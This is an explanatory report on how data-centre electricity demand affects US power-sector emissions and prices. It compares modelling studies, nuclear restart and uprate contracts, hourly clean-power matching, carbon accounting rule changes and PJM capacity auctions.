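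Gagnon and Cole tested the rates by adding 31 different daily patterns of demand to ReEDS and comparing the emissions each one caused with what each rate predicted. The typical error was 131 kg per MWh for the long-run rate, 201 for the average rate and 476 for the short-run rate. The average rate did better than the short-run one by luck, because it wrongly counted nuclear and hydro plants as supplying part of the new load and underestimated new wind and solar by about as much. Because ReEDS also produced the long-run rate, the test shows that the rate summarises the model fairly well, but not that the model predicts what developers will do.

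A better test, proposed by WattTime, would be to give a model data from 20 years ago and compare its predictions with the plants that now exist. Even a good model would fail this test whenever governments did something unexpected, which they often do. For example, EPRI's *Powering Data Centers*, published in October 2024, assumed that the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act would continue, but Congress cut them short nine months later.

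### What a capacity expansion model does

ReEDS is a capacity expansion model. Models of this type choose which plants to build, close and run so that the total cost is as low as possible:

total cost = Σ (capital cost × capacity + running cost × generation), summed over all types of plant

The power stations that are built or kept open must together match demand in every period, have enough capacity for the peak, and comply with state and federal law. A dispatch model, such as the one behind the Dallas Fed estimates, includes the cost of running plants but leaves out the cost of building them or keeping them open.

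Suppose one MW of solar panels costs $80,000 a year to finance and generates 2,190 MWh. If those MWh replace gas generation with a running cost of $25 per MWh, the panels save $54,750 a year, so the model doesn't build them. If the running cost of gas is $47 per MWh, they save $102,930 and the model builds them. At the lower gas cost, a tax credit of $15 per MWh would also make the panels worth building, because the saving and the credit would total $87,600 a year. Gas prices, the cost of clean plants and tax credits account for most of the disagreement between the studies below.

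The models simplify a great deal. For *Data Center Power Play*, Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of ReEDS for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for clean energy. It divides the country into 134 areas, represents each year by 33 typical days cut into three-hour blocks, and solves only every third year. It also assumes that everyone picks the cheapest option, so it leaves out cases where technology companies pay extra to restart a nuclear plant. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) notes that models in the wider literature usually add one kind of large load at a time, although new factories and data centres will need the same power plants in the same years.

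### What the studies find

The published results are easy to misread side by side because they measure the extra load from different starting points. Rhodium Group compares fast data-centre growth with its own central forecast, which already includes substantial growth. Clemmer and colleagues, EPRI, and *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers* (Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues, 2025) compare data-centre growth with no growth. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models the whole economy with and without an AI boom. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from each study's emissions and load, and is blank where the two don't match up well enough.

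| Study | Compared with | Extra load | Main sources of the extra power | Change in US emissions | Tonnes per extra MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2030 | Central forecast | 14% of US generation instead of 10% | Existing gas and coal (55–85%) | About +10% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Rhodium Group, 2035 | Central forecast | 18% instead of 12% | New solar and wind, or new gas | +6 to 13% | 0.15–0.4 |
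| Clemmer and colleagues, 2035 | No data-centre growth | Capacity rises from 31 GW in 2023 to 78 GW in 2030, then more slowly | Gas and coal (over 60%), wind and solar (nearly 40%) | +19% (229 million tonnes) | About 0.5 |
| EPRI, 2035 | No data-centre growth | 5–11% of US demand by 2030, up from 4% | New gas and solar | – | 0.05–0.15 |
| Wade and colleagues, 2030 | No data-centre growth | 4.5 times the 2020 load, including cryptocurrency mines | Coal and gas, with some wind in Texas | +30% (275 million tonnes) | – |
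| Bogmans and colleagues, 2030 | No AI boom | 525 TWh, or 8% of US supply | Close to the existing mix | +5.5% of all greenhouse gases | – |

The power-sector studies mostly agree about 2030. In Rhodium Group's model, faster data-centre growth hardly changes which plants open by then, because connection queues and a shortage of gas turbines already largely determine this. Existing gas and coal plants run more instead, and each extra MWh causes about as much carbon dioxide as in the short-run estimates. The clean plants already on their way are enough to meet the central forecast and replace much of the retiring coal, so only growth beyond the forecast increases fossil generation in the model. With no growth, the same clean plants would have replaced more coal, so the forecast growth would also raise emissions compared with that case.

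By 2035 there has been time for new power stations to be built in the models, and the results vary more widely. Rhodium Group's lowest figure comes from a scenario in which clean technology gets cheaper quickly and fossil fuels are fairly expensive. In that scenario, the faster data-centre growth more than doubles the amount of new solar. The highest figure comes from a scenario with very cheap gas and slow progress in clean technology, where new gas plants dominate.

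EPRI's figures are far lower because its scenarios include the Inflation Reduction Act credits and federal carbon limits on power stations. EPRI found that in the near term the extra generation for data centres is dirtier than the current grid average, because coal and gas plants run more and some close later. By 2035 it is 61 to 84% cleaner than that average. Clemmer and colleagues assumed the 2025 tax law and no carbon limits, and found that gas and coal supplied most of the load. When they restored the tax credits, gas and coal supplied nearly half of the data centres' power until 2032, and wind and solar met almost all the growth after that. In their results, the credits affect total emissions more than the data centres do. Power-station emissions in 2035 are 1% above the 2026 level without the credits and 33% below it with them.

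Clemmer and colleagues also left out the recent rise in gas turbine prices and possible increases in the gas price, so their model may overestimate how much gas capacity will be built. It probably overestimates new wind and solar too, because they left out most of the federal government's recent restrictions on those projects. The two errors affect the emissions estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

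Wade and colleagues' result stands out because their model included the tax credits and still produced a 30% rise in emissions. Emissions rise mainly because more than 25 GW of old coal plants that would otherwise be on course to close keep running, largely to serve data centres. Central and northern Virginia need another 100 TWh a year by 2030 and have too little renewable power nearby to supply it. Running old coal plants is expensive, but over so short a period it costs less than building gas or nuclear plants. In Texas, by contrast, new transmission lines bring in more wind power.

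Largely the same researchers published a fuller version a year later. NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) puts the rise in 2030 emissions at up to 28%. It also finds that cheap gas lowers the grid's emissions before any data centres are added, but makes the increase they cause larger.

For example, a region has 500 MW of gas plants and 500 MW of coal plants, and needs 600 MW from them. If gas is cheap, the gas plants run at full output and coal supplies the other 100 MW. Together they emit 290 tonnes an hour at the emission rates used above. A new 100 MW data centre must then run on coal, which adds 90 tonnes an hour. If gas is expensive, the coal plants run at full output and gas supplies the other 100 MW, and together they emit 490 tonnes an hour. The data centre then adds only 40 tonnes an hour, or nothing if the high gas price makes it worthwhile to build a wind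 farm instead. A study that reports only the increase can therefore make the cleaner grid look worse.

The IMF model, by Bogmans and colleagues, simulates trade, incomes and production in 25 regions of the world, with much less detail about power stations. In its main case the generation mix stays close to the baseline, so emissions from the extra US electricity are closer to the average rate than to the marginal rate. The 5.5% also includes emissions from the wider economic growth that AI brings, which is another reason it isn't comparable with the other rows.

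In the model used by Bogmans and colleagues, an 8% increase in US electricity supply raises the price by only 0.9%, which implies a supply elasticity of about 9. That is more than ten times the figure the Dallas model implies for recent years, and it amounts to assuming that developers can build almost without limit. When Bogmans and colleagues capped the growth of wind and solar and allowed no extra investment in the grid, the price rose by 8.6%. Without the grid investment, AI firms also took electricity from other industries, and growth in energy-intensive manufacturing slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year. So even in a longer-run model, AI firms displace other electricity users when construction is constrained.

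There is less evidence for countries outside the United States. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) cites IEA projections that non-renewable sources will supply more than half of the additional electricity for the world's data centres up to 2035. Gas generation alone is projected to rise by 220 to 285 TWh, mainly in the United States and the Middle East.

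### Old plants that stay open

Some owners' plans already match what the coal-heavy models predict. Huang and colleagues report that Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, has told regulators it may have to postpone some fossil-plant closures and build more gas plants. Dominion attributes this to data centres, other growth in demand and a shortage of transmission lines. Clemmer and colleagues cite a review of 75 utilities' long-term plans, in which many utilities give data-centre growth as a reason to keep coal plants or build gas ones.

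These plans are good evidence of what utilities intend, but weaker evidence that data centres are the cause. Regulated utilities earn a return on their investments, so they gain from forecasting high demand, and data centres are an easy justification for keeping plants they wanted to keep anyway. If a utility keeps a coal plant open for a data centre that nobody builds, the plant still emits, but no study that starts from data centres' electricity use will count those emissions.

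The federal government has kept other plants open by order. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to require a plant to run in an emergency, for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used it to stop the closure of J.H. Campbell, a large coal plant in Michigan, eight days before its last scheduled day. A week later it did the same for two oil- and gas-burning units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. It then renewed both orders, and by the end of the year it had issued similar ones for coal units in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado.

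It is hard to say how much of this to attribute to data centres. An April 2025 executive order telling the department to make more use of this power names AI data centres as a cause of rising demand. But the same administration supports coal for other reasons, and the owners of these plants had judged that they could close them with the demand they then expected. Because the closures had set dates and planned replacements, it is unusually clear what would have happened without the orders, but it is unclear what the orders would have looked like without data centres.

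Coal output is also a poor guide. US coal plants generated over a tenth more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but gas was much more expensive in 2025, which by itself moves coal plants up the merit order. Clemmer and colleagues project that, under current policy, coal generation will fall until 2029 as plants close, then stay roughly level because the remaining plants run harder. They project a larger change in gas, with more than 90 GW of new plants by 2035.

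### Under an emissions cap

This changes where the law limits total emissions. The European Union's Emissions Trading System covers power stations and heavy industry, and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) covers power stations in a group of north-eastern US states. In both, regulators issue a limited number of tradable permits each year, each allowing one tonne of carbon dioxide (in RGGI, one slightly smaller US ton). When the limit binds, extra demand from a data centre mainly raises the permit price.

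The hypothetical plants show how the adjustment works. Coal costs $31 per MWh to run and emits 0.9 tonnes, and gas costs $47 and emits 0.4. With a permit price of P, the two cost the same when

31 + 0.9 × P = 47 + 0.4 × P

which gives P = $32 per tonne. Below that price coal runs first, and above it gas does. Suppose a data centre takes 100 MWh from gas plants, adding 40 tonnes. To stay within the cap, other generation has to cut 40 tonnes, and each MWh that moves from coal to gas saves 0.5. So 80 MWh have to move, at an extra cost of $1,280. The permit price rises until owners find this worthwhile. Every buyer of electricity then pays more, because the cost of permits feeds into the wholesale price. Total emissions stay where they were.

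In Europe, some of the cut in emissions may come from cement works or steel plants, so data centres could displace other users even when the grid has plenty of capacity. A higher permit price also makes new wind and solar farms more profitable, so over several years part of the adjustment comes from building them.

Emissions do rise if the supply of permits responds to demand, as it does in both systems. The European system withholds permits from auction when companies have built up a large surplus, and cancels some of them. Extra demand from data centres uses up the surplus faster, so the system cancels fewer permits and total emissions over the years are higher. RGGI releases additional permits when the price passes a set level. Politicians can also loosen a future cap if permits become too expensive, and a large unforeseen load makes this more likely.

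A cap that covers only some states has a further weakness, since power can come from outside it. RGGI has never covered plants in Ohio or West Virginia. In Wade and colleagues' model, demand in Virginia raises the emission rate of generation in the western part of PJM, which includes both states, from 0.42 to 0.48 tonnes per MWh.

Some models leave out emissions caps. Bogmans and colleagues project that AI will raise Europe's greenhouse gas emissions by 3.7% in 2030, which probably overstates the effect under a binding cap, because the cap would prevent much of that increase. EPRI modelled a cap on the whole US economy that reaches net zero by 2050. In those scenarios, data centres still raised power-station emissions slightly, and other sectors cut theirs by the same amount. The US has no such national cap. Clemmer and colleagues included RGGI and California's cap in their current-policy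 scenario and still found a 19% increase in national emissions, because most American coal and gas plants are in states with no cap.

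## When do contracts and on-site power plants bring new supply?

Data-centre companies can influence which power stations exist more directly than through wholesale prices, either by signing a long contract with a plant or by building one of their own. A contract brings additional supply only if nobody would have built, restarted or kept open the plant without the buyer:

additional output = output with the contract − output without it

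Meters record how much a plant generates, but how much it would have generated without the contract is a judgement, often a probability. Suppose the owner of a closed 800 MW reactor had a 60% chance of restarting it anyway. A contract that makes the restart certain adds 320 MW on average (40% of 800). A buyer that claims all 800 MW is assuming that the reactor had no chance of restarting without the contract.

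### How a contract can get a plant built

Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost a lot to build and little to run, so the price they need depends heavily on the cost of finance. Wholesale prices can stay low for years, which makes lenders cautious. A power purchase agreement fixes the price, so lenders will fund more of the plant at a lower interest rate, and shareholders accept a smaller return.

In a made-up example, one MW of wind capacity costs $1.5 million to build and $8 per MWh to run, and generates 3,300 MWh a year for 25 years.

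| | No contract | Long contract |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed share and interest rate | 40% at 7% | 75% at 6% |
| Return that shareholders require | 12% | 10% |
| Average cost of finance | 10% | 7% |
| Price needed per MWh | $58 | $47 |

If the developer expects an average market price of $50, the wind farm goes ahead only with the contract. The buyer could pay $49 and still be the reason the farm exists. In return for the lower price, the buyer takes on the risk that market prices fall below $49.

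A contract adds no new supply if a utility or another company would have offered the same terms. It also adds little if something other than money, such as the wait for a grid connection, is holding projects back. In that case, a contract signed now may determine which projects in the queue get finance first without increasing the number that connect.

A new plant can also crowd out another one. A contracted wind farm lowers wholesale prices in windy hours, and a second developer nearby may then cancel. If so, total wind output is the same as it would have been without the contract, even though the first farm would not exist without the buyer.

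Certificates sold apart from the electricity are the least likely purchase to bring new supply, because the surplus of existing clean power keeps their price too low to pay for much construction. A contract with a wind or solar farm that already has its finance is hardly more likely to do so. A contract signed before the developer has raised the money is much more likely to add supply, although this still depends on what other buyers would have done.

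### Contracts with running reactors

American nuclear contracts make the test easier to apply, because each involves a known plant with a known history.

| Plants and buyer | Signed | Existing output | New or returning output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Beach, Wisconsin (Oracle) | October 2026 | A portion of the plant | None | Needs state approval |
| Clinton, Illinois (Meta) | June 2025 | About 1,100 MW | 30 MW | Starts June 2027 |
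| Constellation reactors in PJM (Google) | October 2026 | 2,700 MW | 890 MW | First new output due by 2028 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa (Google) | October 2025 | None | 615 MW | Restart due by early 2029 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania (Microsoft) | September 2024 | None | 835 MW | Restart due in 2027 |

Oracle's purchase does not increase output at the Point Beach nuclear plant. Oracle says it will absorb about $300 million of the plant's rising costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). If so, other Wisconsin customers will pay less than they otherwise would.

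Meta's contract with the Clinton nuclear plant is harder to judge. Converge Digest's *Meta Taps Illinois Nuclear Plant to Power AI Future* recounts that the plant was losing money and nearly closed in 2017 as a result. Illinois rescued it with a subsidy that electricity customers fund. The subsidy ends in 2027, when Meta's 20-year contract begins. KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy* reports that the plant was in danger of closing at that point, and a Business Wire release from Constellation, the plant's owner, says the deal prevents the harm a closure would do.

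Clinton might have stayed open without Meta's contract. Constellation applied to renew the plant's operating licence in early 2024, more than a year before Meta signed, which suggests it didn't expect to close the plant. In 2022, Congress had also created a tax credit for running reactors that pays more when power prices fall. That credit expires after 2032, though, and Meta's contract lasts until 2047, so the contract may matter more in its later years than at the start.

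If p is the chance that Clinton would have closed without the deal, the expected addition is roughly:

30 MW + p × 1,100 MW

That is 140 MW at 10% and 580 MW at 50%. A figure nearer 140 MW looks more plausible for the first few years. Illinois might also have extended its subsidy, in which case Meta's money replaced what electricity customers would have paid and did not keep any plant open.

Google's deal for 2,700 MW of existing output seems less likely than Meta's to prevent plant closures. Constellation says the 15-year agreement will keep the plants economically viable, but it is also investing more than $4.3 billion to get extra power out of its reactors in the same region, which owners rarely do with plants they are about to shut.

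### Output increases

Owners can uprate a reactor, meaning raise its output, by replacing its turbines, steam generators and control systems. Google's 890 MW of uprates will come from 11 Constellation reactors at six plants, under a separate 20-year contract. Only about a quarter of the 3,590 MW in the two Google agreements is therefore new. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026), Google's head of energy puts the company's total at over 1.5 GW of new nuclear capacity. The Constellation uprates, Duane Arnold and a smaller Georgia agreement add up to about that much, so the total appears to correctly exclude the other 2,700 MW, which is not new.

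Google argues that Constellation needed guaranteed revenue before it could invest, and the published cost gives this some support. At $4.3 billion for 890 MW, the cost is about $4.8 million per MW. Spread over 20 years, with the reactors running 90% of the time and the finance costs from the wind example, that comes to about $58 per MWh with a contract and $72 without. If energy sells for $50 per MWh and capacity payments add $11, the owner earns $61, which covers the cost only with the contract.

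The margin is thin, though, and tax credits, cheap federal loans or a somewhat higher power price could make the investment profitable without Google. The Department of Energy is already lending billions of dollars for upgrades at running plants and has its own target of 5 GW from uprates and restarts by 2030. There are also other buyers, such as Walmart, which agreed in June to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Some of these upgrades would probably have happened eventually, and for those Google's deal only brings the new supply sooner.

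Amazon signed a similar 20-year contract on 30 September 2026 to support a 190 MW increase at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, as Walton (2026) reports in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*. Google's Georgia agreement covers about 96 MW. Google has also contracted for up to half the capacity of Finland's Loviisa plant, to support upgrades and extend its life to 2050. Finland is under the European Union's emissions cap, so extra output there would mostly lower the permit price and might barely cut total emissions.

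### Restarts

Crane and Duane Arnold are the plants most likely to count as additional supply. Crane is the former Three Mile Island unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Its owner shut it in 2019 with 15 years left on the licence. Duane Arnold closed in 2020, a few weeks early, after a storm damaged it. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) attributes the closures largely to the cost of the plants' power. In Iowa, forecasters expected wind and other cheaper sources to save customers $300 million. Both plants had begun the process of permanent closure, so they would probably have stayed shut without the data-centre buyers.

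If both run 90% of the time, they will generate about 11 TWh a year, a sixth of the increase in US data-centre electricity use that the Berkeley model projects for 2026. In the hypothetical grid where a 300 MW data centre raised emissions from 200 to 320 tonnes an hour, restarting a 300 MW reactor would bring them back to 200.

Palisades, a closed reactor in Michigan, is the best argument that restarts don't depend on contracts with technology companies. Its owner is trying to restart it without one, using state funding and a $1.5 billion federal loan. Public money and higher power prices were evidently enough to get the restart under way, but it is unclear whether they are enough to finish it, since the owner paused fuel loading this year after a fuel assembly tilted.

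The other two restarts also rely on federal loans. The government has lent $1 billion for Crane and up to $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). A cheap loan helps a restart in much the same way as a long contract, by lowering the cost of finance. If Duane Arnold needs both the loan and Google's contract, it would stay shut if either were missing, so Google and the government can each truthfully claim all 615 MW. Adding their claims together would count the plant's output twice.

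Crane's contribution also depends on whether we measure annual energy or capacity at peak demand. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that in June federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid capacity rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia. Crane could add as little as 75 MW at the peak if the Philadelphia plant would otherwise have stayed available, but would add its full 835 MW if that plant was closing anyway. Either way, most of Crane's annual energy is extra as long as the Philadelphia plant seldom runs.

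Neither reactor is certain to return on time. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after starting decommissioning. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the project is ahead of schedule, but in late September the regulator still had to decide on an exemption and three licence amendments. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the owners are not spending enough to restore the plants safely. If a data centre opens before the reactor restarts, other plants have to supply it until then.

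The American plant restarts and output increases described here total about 2,650 MW. If all of them go ahead and none would have happened otherwise, they will add roughly 21 TWh a year. That is 5% of the growth the Berkeley model projects for US data centres between 2025 and 2030, and some of that supply will not arrive until 2032.

### On-site gas plants

A gas plant on a data centre's own site counts as new supply more easily than most contracts do, since nobody would have built it there otherwise. Its power doesn't pass through the public grid, so serving the data centre this way doesn't raise the wholesale price by making grid operators use more expensive plants.

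Most of the on-site gas plants that the IEA forecasts for 2030 are still only planned. If they serve 80 to 180 TWh of demand a year and emit 0.4 to 0.55 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they will add roughly 30 to 100 million tonnes annually. Where coal often supplies the grid's extra power, an on-site gas plant can emit less per MWh than a grid connection would in the data centre's first years. Over twenty years, the on-site plant tends to emit more, because new wind and solar can be built to supply the grid while the plant keeps burning gas.

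On-site plants may also take equipment from other buyers. Suppose manufacturers can deliver only ten 300 MW turbines next year, and utilities would otherwise buy them all. If data-centre companies take three, the country gets the same total new capacity, but the grid gets 900 MW less. This is more serious for other customers than a change in who gets the credit for a reactor's output, because the equipment itself goes to a different buyer.

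On-site plants also need more of the scarce turbines to serve the same demand, because a site without grid backup needs more spare capacity. A large grid spreads the risk of breakdowns across hundreds of plants and typically keeps a reserve margin of 15 to 20%. Serving 1,000 MW of data centres might therefore require 1,300 to 1,700 MW of capacity on site, compared with perhaps 1,200 MW on the grid.

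Some on-site plants compete little with utilities for turbines because they use engines, fuel cells or small turbines derived from aircraft engines, which utilities seldom buy in bulk. Manufacturers can also expand if orders stay high. So the loss to the grid is probably large for the next few years and smaller after that.

Fuel is less of a constraint. Generating 80 to 180 TWh in ordinary gas plants would take about 2 to 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 2 to 4% of US production. That is enough to raise the price of gas somewhat, which would make gas plants on the grid more expensive to run. Grid customers could therefore pay more because of data centres that never connect to the grid.

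### Annual and hourly matching

Most corporate claims to use clean electricity rely on annual matching, in which a company buys as many MWh of clean power over the year as it consumes. Hourly matching requires that the clean power be generated in the same hour the company uses it. A data centre that draws 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. A 400 MW solar farm might generate that much each day between 8 am and 6 pm, which would satisfy annual matching. But the data centre can use only 1,000 MWh of it directly. The other 1,400 MWh goes to the grid, and gas plants supply the 1,400 MWh that the data centre needs at night. To match every hour, the company also needs a battery that can store the surplus for the night.

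Here are the emissions the data centre adds in tonnes a day, assuming gas plants emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh and the battery loses nothing:

| | Solar farm only (annual match) | Solar farm and battery (hourly match) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer causes the building, and surplus solar replaces gas | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer causes the building, but half the surplus goes to waste | 280 | 0 |
| Developers would have built everything anyway, and surplus solar replaces gas | 960 | 960 |

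Hourly matching helps in the middle row, on grids that already have more midday solar power than they can use. It makes no difference in the bottom row, where either kind of matching only changes who gets the credit.

Modelling suggests that annual matching often adds little new clean supply. In *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024) modelled groups of companies buying clean power on the western US grid, with the model free to choose which plants to build. They compared annual matching, hourly matching and a third strategy of buying enough clean power to avoid as much carbon dioxide as the companies' consumption causes. Annual matching and the third strategy barely changed the grid's long-run emissions, because companies bought the cheapest wind and solar power, which developers would mostly have built anyway. Hourly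 matching cut emissions but cost noticeably more, because companies had to pay for storage and for plants that can run in the evening.

Riepin and Brown (2024) reached similar conclusions for four European countries in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement*. Hourly matching lowered emissions for both the buyers and the rest of the system. Hourly matching of 90 to 95% of consumption cost only slightly more than annual matching, but the last few per cent were expensive to match with wind, solar and batteries alone. Long-duration storage or clean plants that can run on demand cut that cost considerably.

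Both results depend on a requirement that buyers use new plants. Without it, a company can match its electricity use in nearly every hour by contracting with a forty-year-old reactor such as Susquehanna, and no new plant gets built. The models also assume that developers can build any profitable project. If a grid-connection queue fixes the number of new batteries and solar farms, a buyer that needs to match every hour may outbid another company for them without adding any supply.

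### The revision of the carbon accounting rules

Most large companies report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Under its Scope 2 rules, which cover purchased electricity, they report two totals. The location-based total uses the average emission rate of the local grid, and the market-based total counts certificates and contracts, as Trellis explains. A data centre supplied by gas plants can therefore report zero market-based emissions from its electricity.

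On 20 October 2025 the Protocol proposed to tighten the rules for that second total, according to a paper distributed by Britain's Financial Reporting Council. A company could count clean power only if the plant generated it in the same hour the company used it, and in a market from which the plant could deliver it to the company. For consumption not covered by a contract, companies would use the emission rate of unclaimed electricity, or a fossil-fuel rate where no such figure exists. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) also describes exemptions from hourly matching for most organisations, standard consumption profiles for those without hourly data, a phased introduction and protection for existing contracts.

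The proposal includes those two matching tests but not the third, which would require the plant to be new. The company with the 400 MW solar farm and no battery now reports zero emissions. Under the proposal, it would report 700 tonnes a day for the 1,400 MWh it uses each night, at 0.5 tonnes per MWh. A company that took over an old reactor's output would still report almost nothing. The rule would therefore raise reported emissions for a buyer that may have added supply, but not for one that probably didn't. It would encourage building only if clean power became scarce in some hours, and existing reactors and dams make that less likely at night.

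Companies objected for other reasons. The consultation drew 1,072 responses from 56 countries, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). Of the 909 respondents who answered on hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, One Stop ESG (2026) reports. Only 12% of companies were in favour, and 59% of 875 respondents opposed the location rule. Apple, Amazon and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric warned that tougher reporting would slow companies' move to clean energy, according to Decarbon's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol that tougher Scope 2 reporting*. They worry that companies will buy less clean power if it costs more and earns less credit. Most of the companies that answered would bear the cost of the rules, so their responses are better evidence of how hard the rules would be to adopt than of whether the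 rules would cut emissions.

Google, the best-known company on the other side, has aimed since 2020 to match its consumption with clean power in every hour. Amazon and Meta have backed a rival approach through the Emissions First Partnership. A company would estimate the emissions its consumption causes, subtract those its clean purchases avoid, and be free to buy anywhere. If the data centre causes 960 tonnes of emissions a day, it could offset them by buying 2,400 MWh of solar power where solar replaces gas, or about 1,070 MWh where it replaces coal at 0.9 tonnes per MWh. Money would then go to the dirtiest grids, where a solar farm avoids the most emissions.

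The calculation works only if the solar farm is additional. If developers would have built it anyway, the company has subtracted 960 tonnes of emissions that its purchase did not avoid. The third strategy in the model by Xu and colleagues, which had so little effect, was essentially this one. Avoided emissions also have to be calculated from marginal emission rates, which are much harder to verify than meter readings. Unlike hourly matching, the approach addresses the right question, which is how a purchase changes emissions, but it needs a strict test of what would have happened without the buyer.

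The GHG Protocol has consulted separately on avoided emissions, as a possible additional report that would sit alongside Scope 2 rather than replace it. Its *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises the answers. The regional breakdown implies fewer than 200 responses, a small fraction of the number the main proposal received.

The Protocol has not adopted either version. It has reconvened its working group and, according to One Stop ESG, signalled a change of direction on hourly matching. In July, Argus Media expected a second consultation later in 2026 and a final standard in 2027. By mid-August, Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, did not expect the consultation before the second quarter of 2027, which would make a final standard that year difficult. The Science Based Targets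 initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has moved sooner. Its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

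## What happens when generating capacity is short?

Most estimates of how data centres affect prices and emissions assume that existing power stations can generate more or that new ones can be built in time. Where neither is true, supply and demand must still balance. Prices may rise until some users cut back, or the grid may run with less spare capacity. Grid companies may refuse to connect the data centre, and in an emergency operators disconnect some users. Other users go without electricity in only some of these cases. In the rest, they get the same amount but pay more or face a greater risk of a blackout.

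### Why supply stops responding

On the hottest evenings, almost every plant is already at full output, and higher prices cannot make those plants produce more. Increasing supply then requires a new plant, which needs a site, permits, equipment and a grid connection.

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest part of adding generating capacity. PJM's latest round of applications contains 811 projects with about 220 GW of capacity, according to a generators' trade group quoted in Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. That is more than the region's current capacity. Even so, Modo Energy's *PJM Market Outlook Report July 2026* (2026), an analysis for battery investors, gives 2033 as the earliest date the queue could close PJM's capacity gap.

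New gas plants also have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to have about 80 GW of orders and reservations by the end of the year. It planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new buyer would wait around four years for a turbine and then have to finish the plant.

Limited transmission capacity can leave one area short of power while its neighbour has idle plants. In PJM's latest calculations, late upgrades significantly changed how much power the mid-Atlantic states and Dominion's part of Virginia can count on importing.

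### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM runs a capacity market, an auction that pays generators in advance to be available, separately from any payment for energy. The figures below cover June 2028 to May 2029.

1. PJM forecasts the year's highest demand, using what local utilities report about data centres and other large customers. The forecast was about 166,000 MW.
2. It sets a reserve large enough that it expects to run short on no more than one day in ten years. The target was 20% above peak demand.
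3. It converts that target into accredited capacity, which is a plant's maximum output marked down for how it is likely to perform when the grid is strained. The requirement came to 156,013 MW.
4. Plant owners offer their capacity and the lowest price they will take. Most existing plants have to take part. Customers can offer to cut their use instead.
5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until they meet a demand curve that pays more when capacity is below the target and less when there is plenty. Everyone accepted gets the same price per megawatt-day, except that an area with full import lines can clear at a higher one.
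6. Electricity suppliers pay for the capacity, broadly in proportion to their customers' use at the peak, and pass the cost on.

Some utilities opt out and secure their own capacity, which came to another 10,864 MW for 2028/29.

### The last four auctions

For 2024/25 the price had been $28.92 per megawatt-day. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results since then:

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total charges | Reserve bought | Reserve target | Shortfall (accredited MW) |
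|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% | none |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% | 6,517 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% | 6,831 |

The cap came from a settlement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had complained to FERC about the first of these prices. The cap is paired with a floor, which was $175 in the latest auction, and both now apply through the 2029/30 auction. The total charges overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or hold contracts that protect them from the auction price.

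PJM also simulated the latest auction without the cap. The price would have been 71% higher, at $554.72, and total charges would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. PJM would have bought only 77 MW (0.06%) more capacity, because owners had already sold 138,318 of the 139,595 MW they offered. The simulated supply elasticity is about 0.001. The simulation reuses the owners' actual offers, and PJM acknowledges that it does not know what they would have offered without a cap.

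So the cap probably saved customers a lot of money that year with little loss of capacity. Its effect on later years is harder to judge. Building a large gas plant now costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, according to a BNP Paribas analyst quoted by Power Magazine. Spread over 25 years at a 10% cost of finance, that is about $330,000 per MW each year. A capacity price of $325 per MW-day brings in at most $118,625 of that. The plant would need to earn the remaining $212,000 from selling energy, which is about $30 per MWh above its running costs if it ran 7,000 hours a year. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need significantly more than the capped price.

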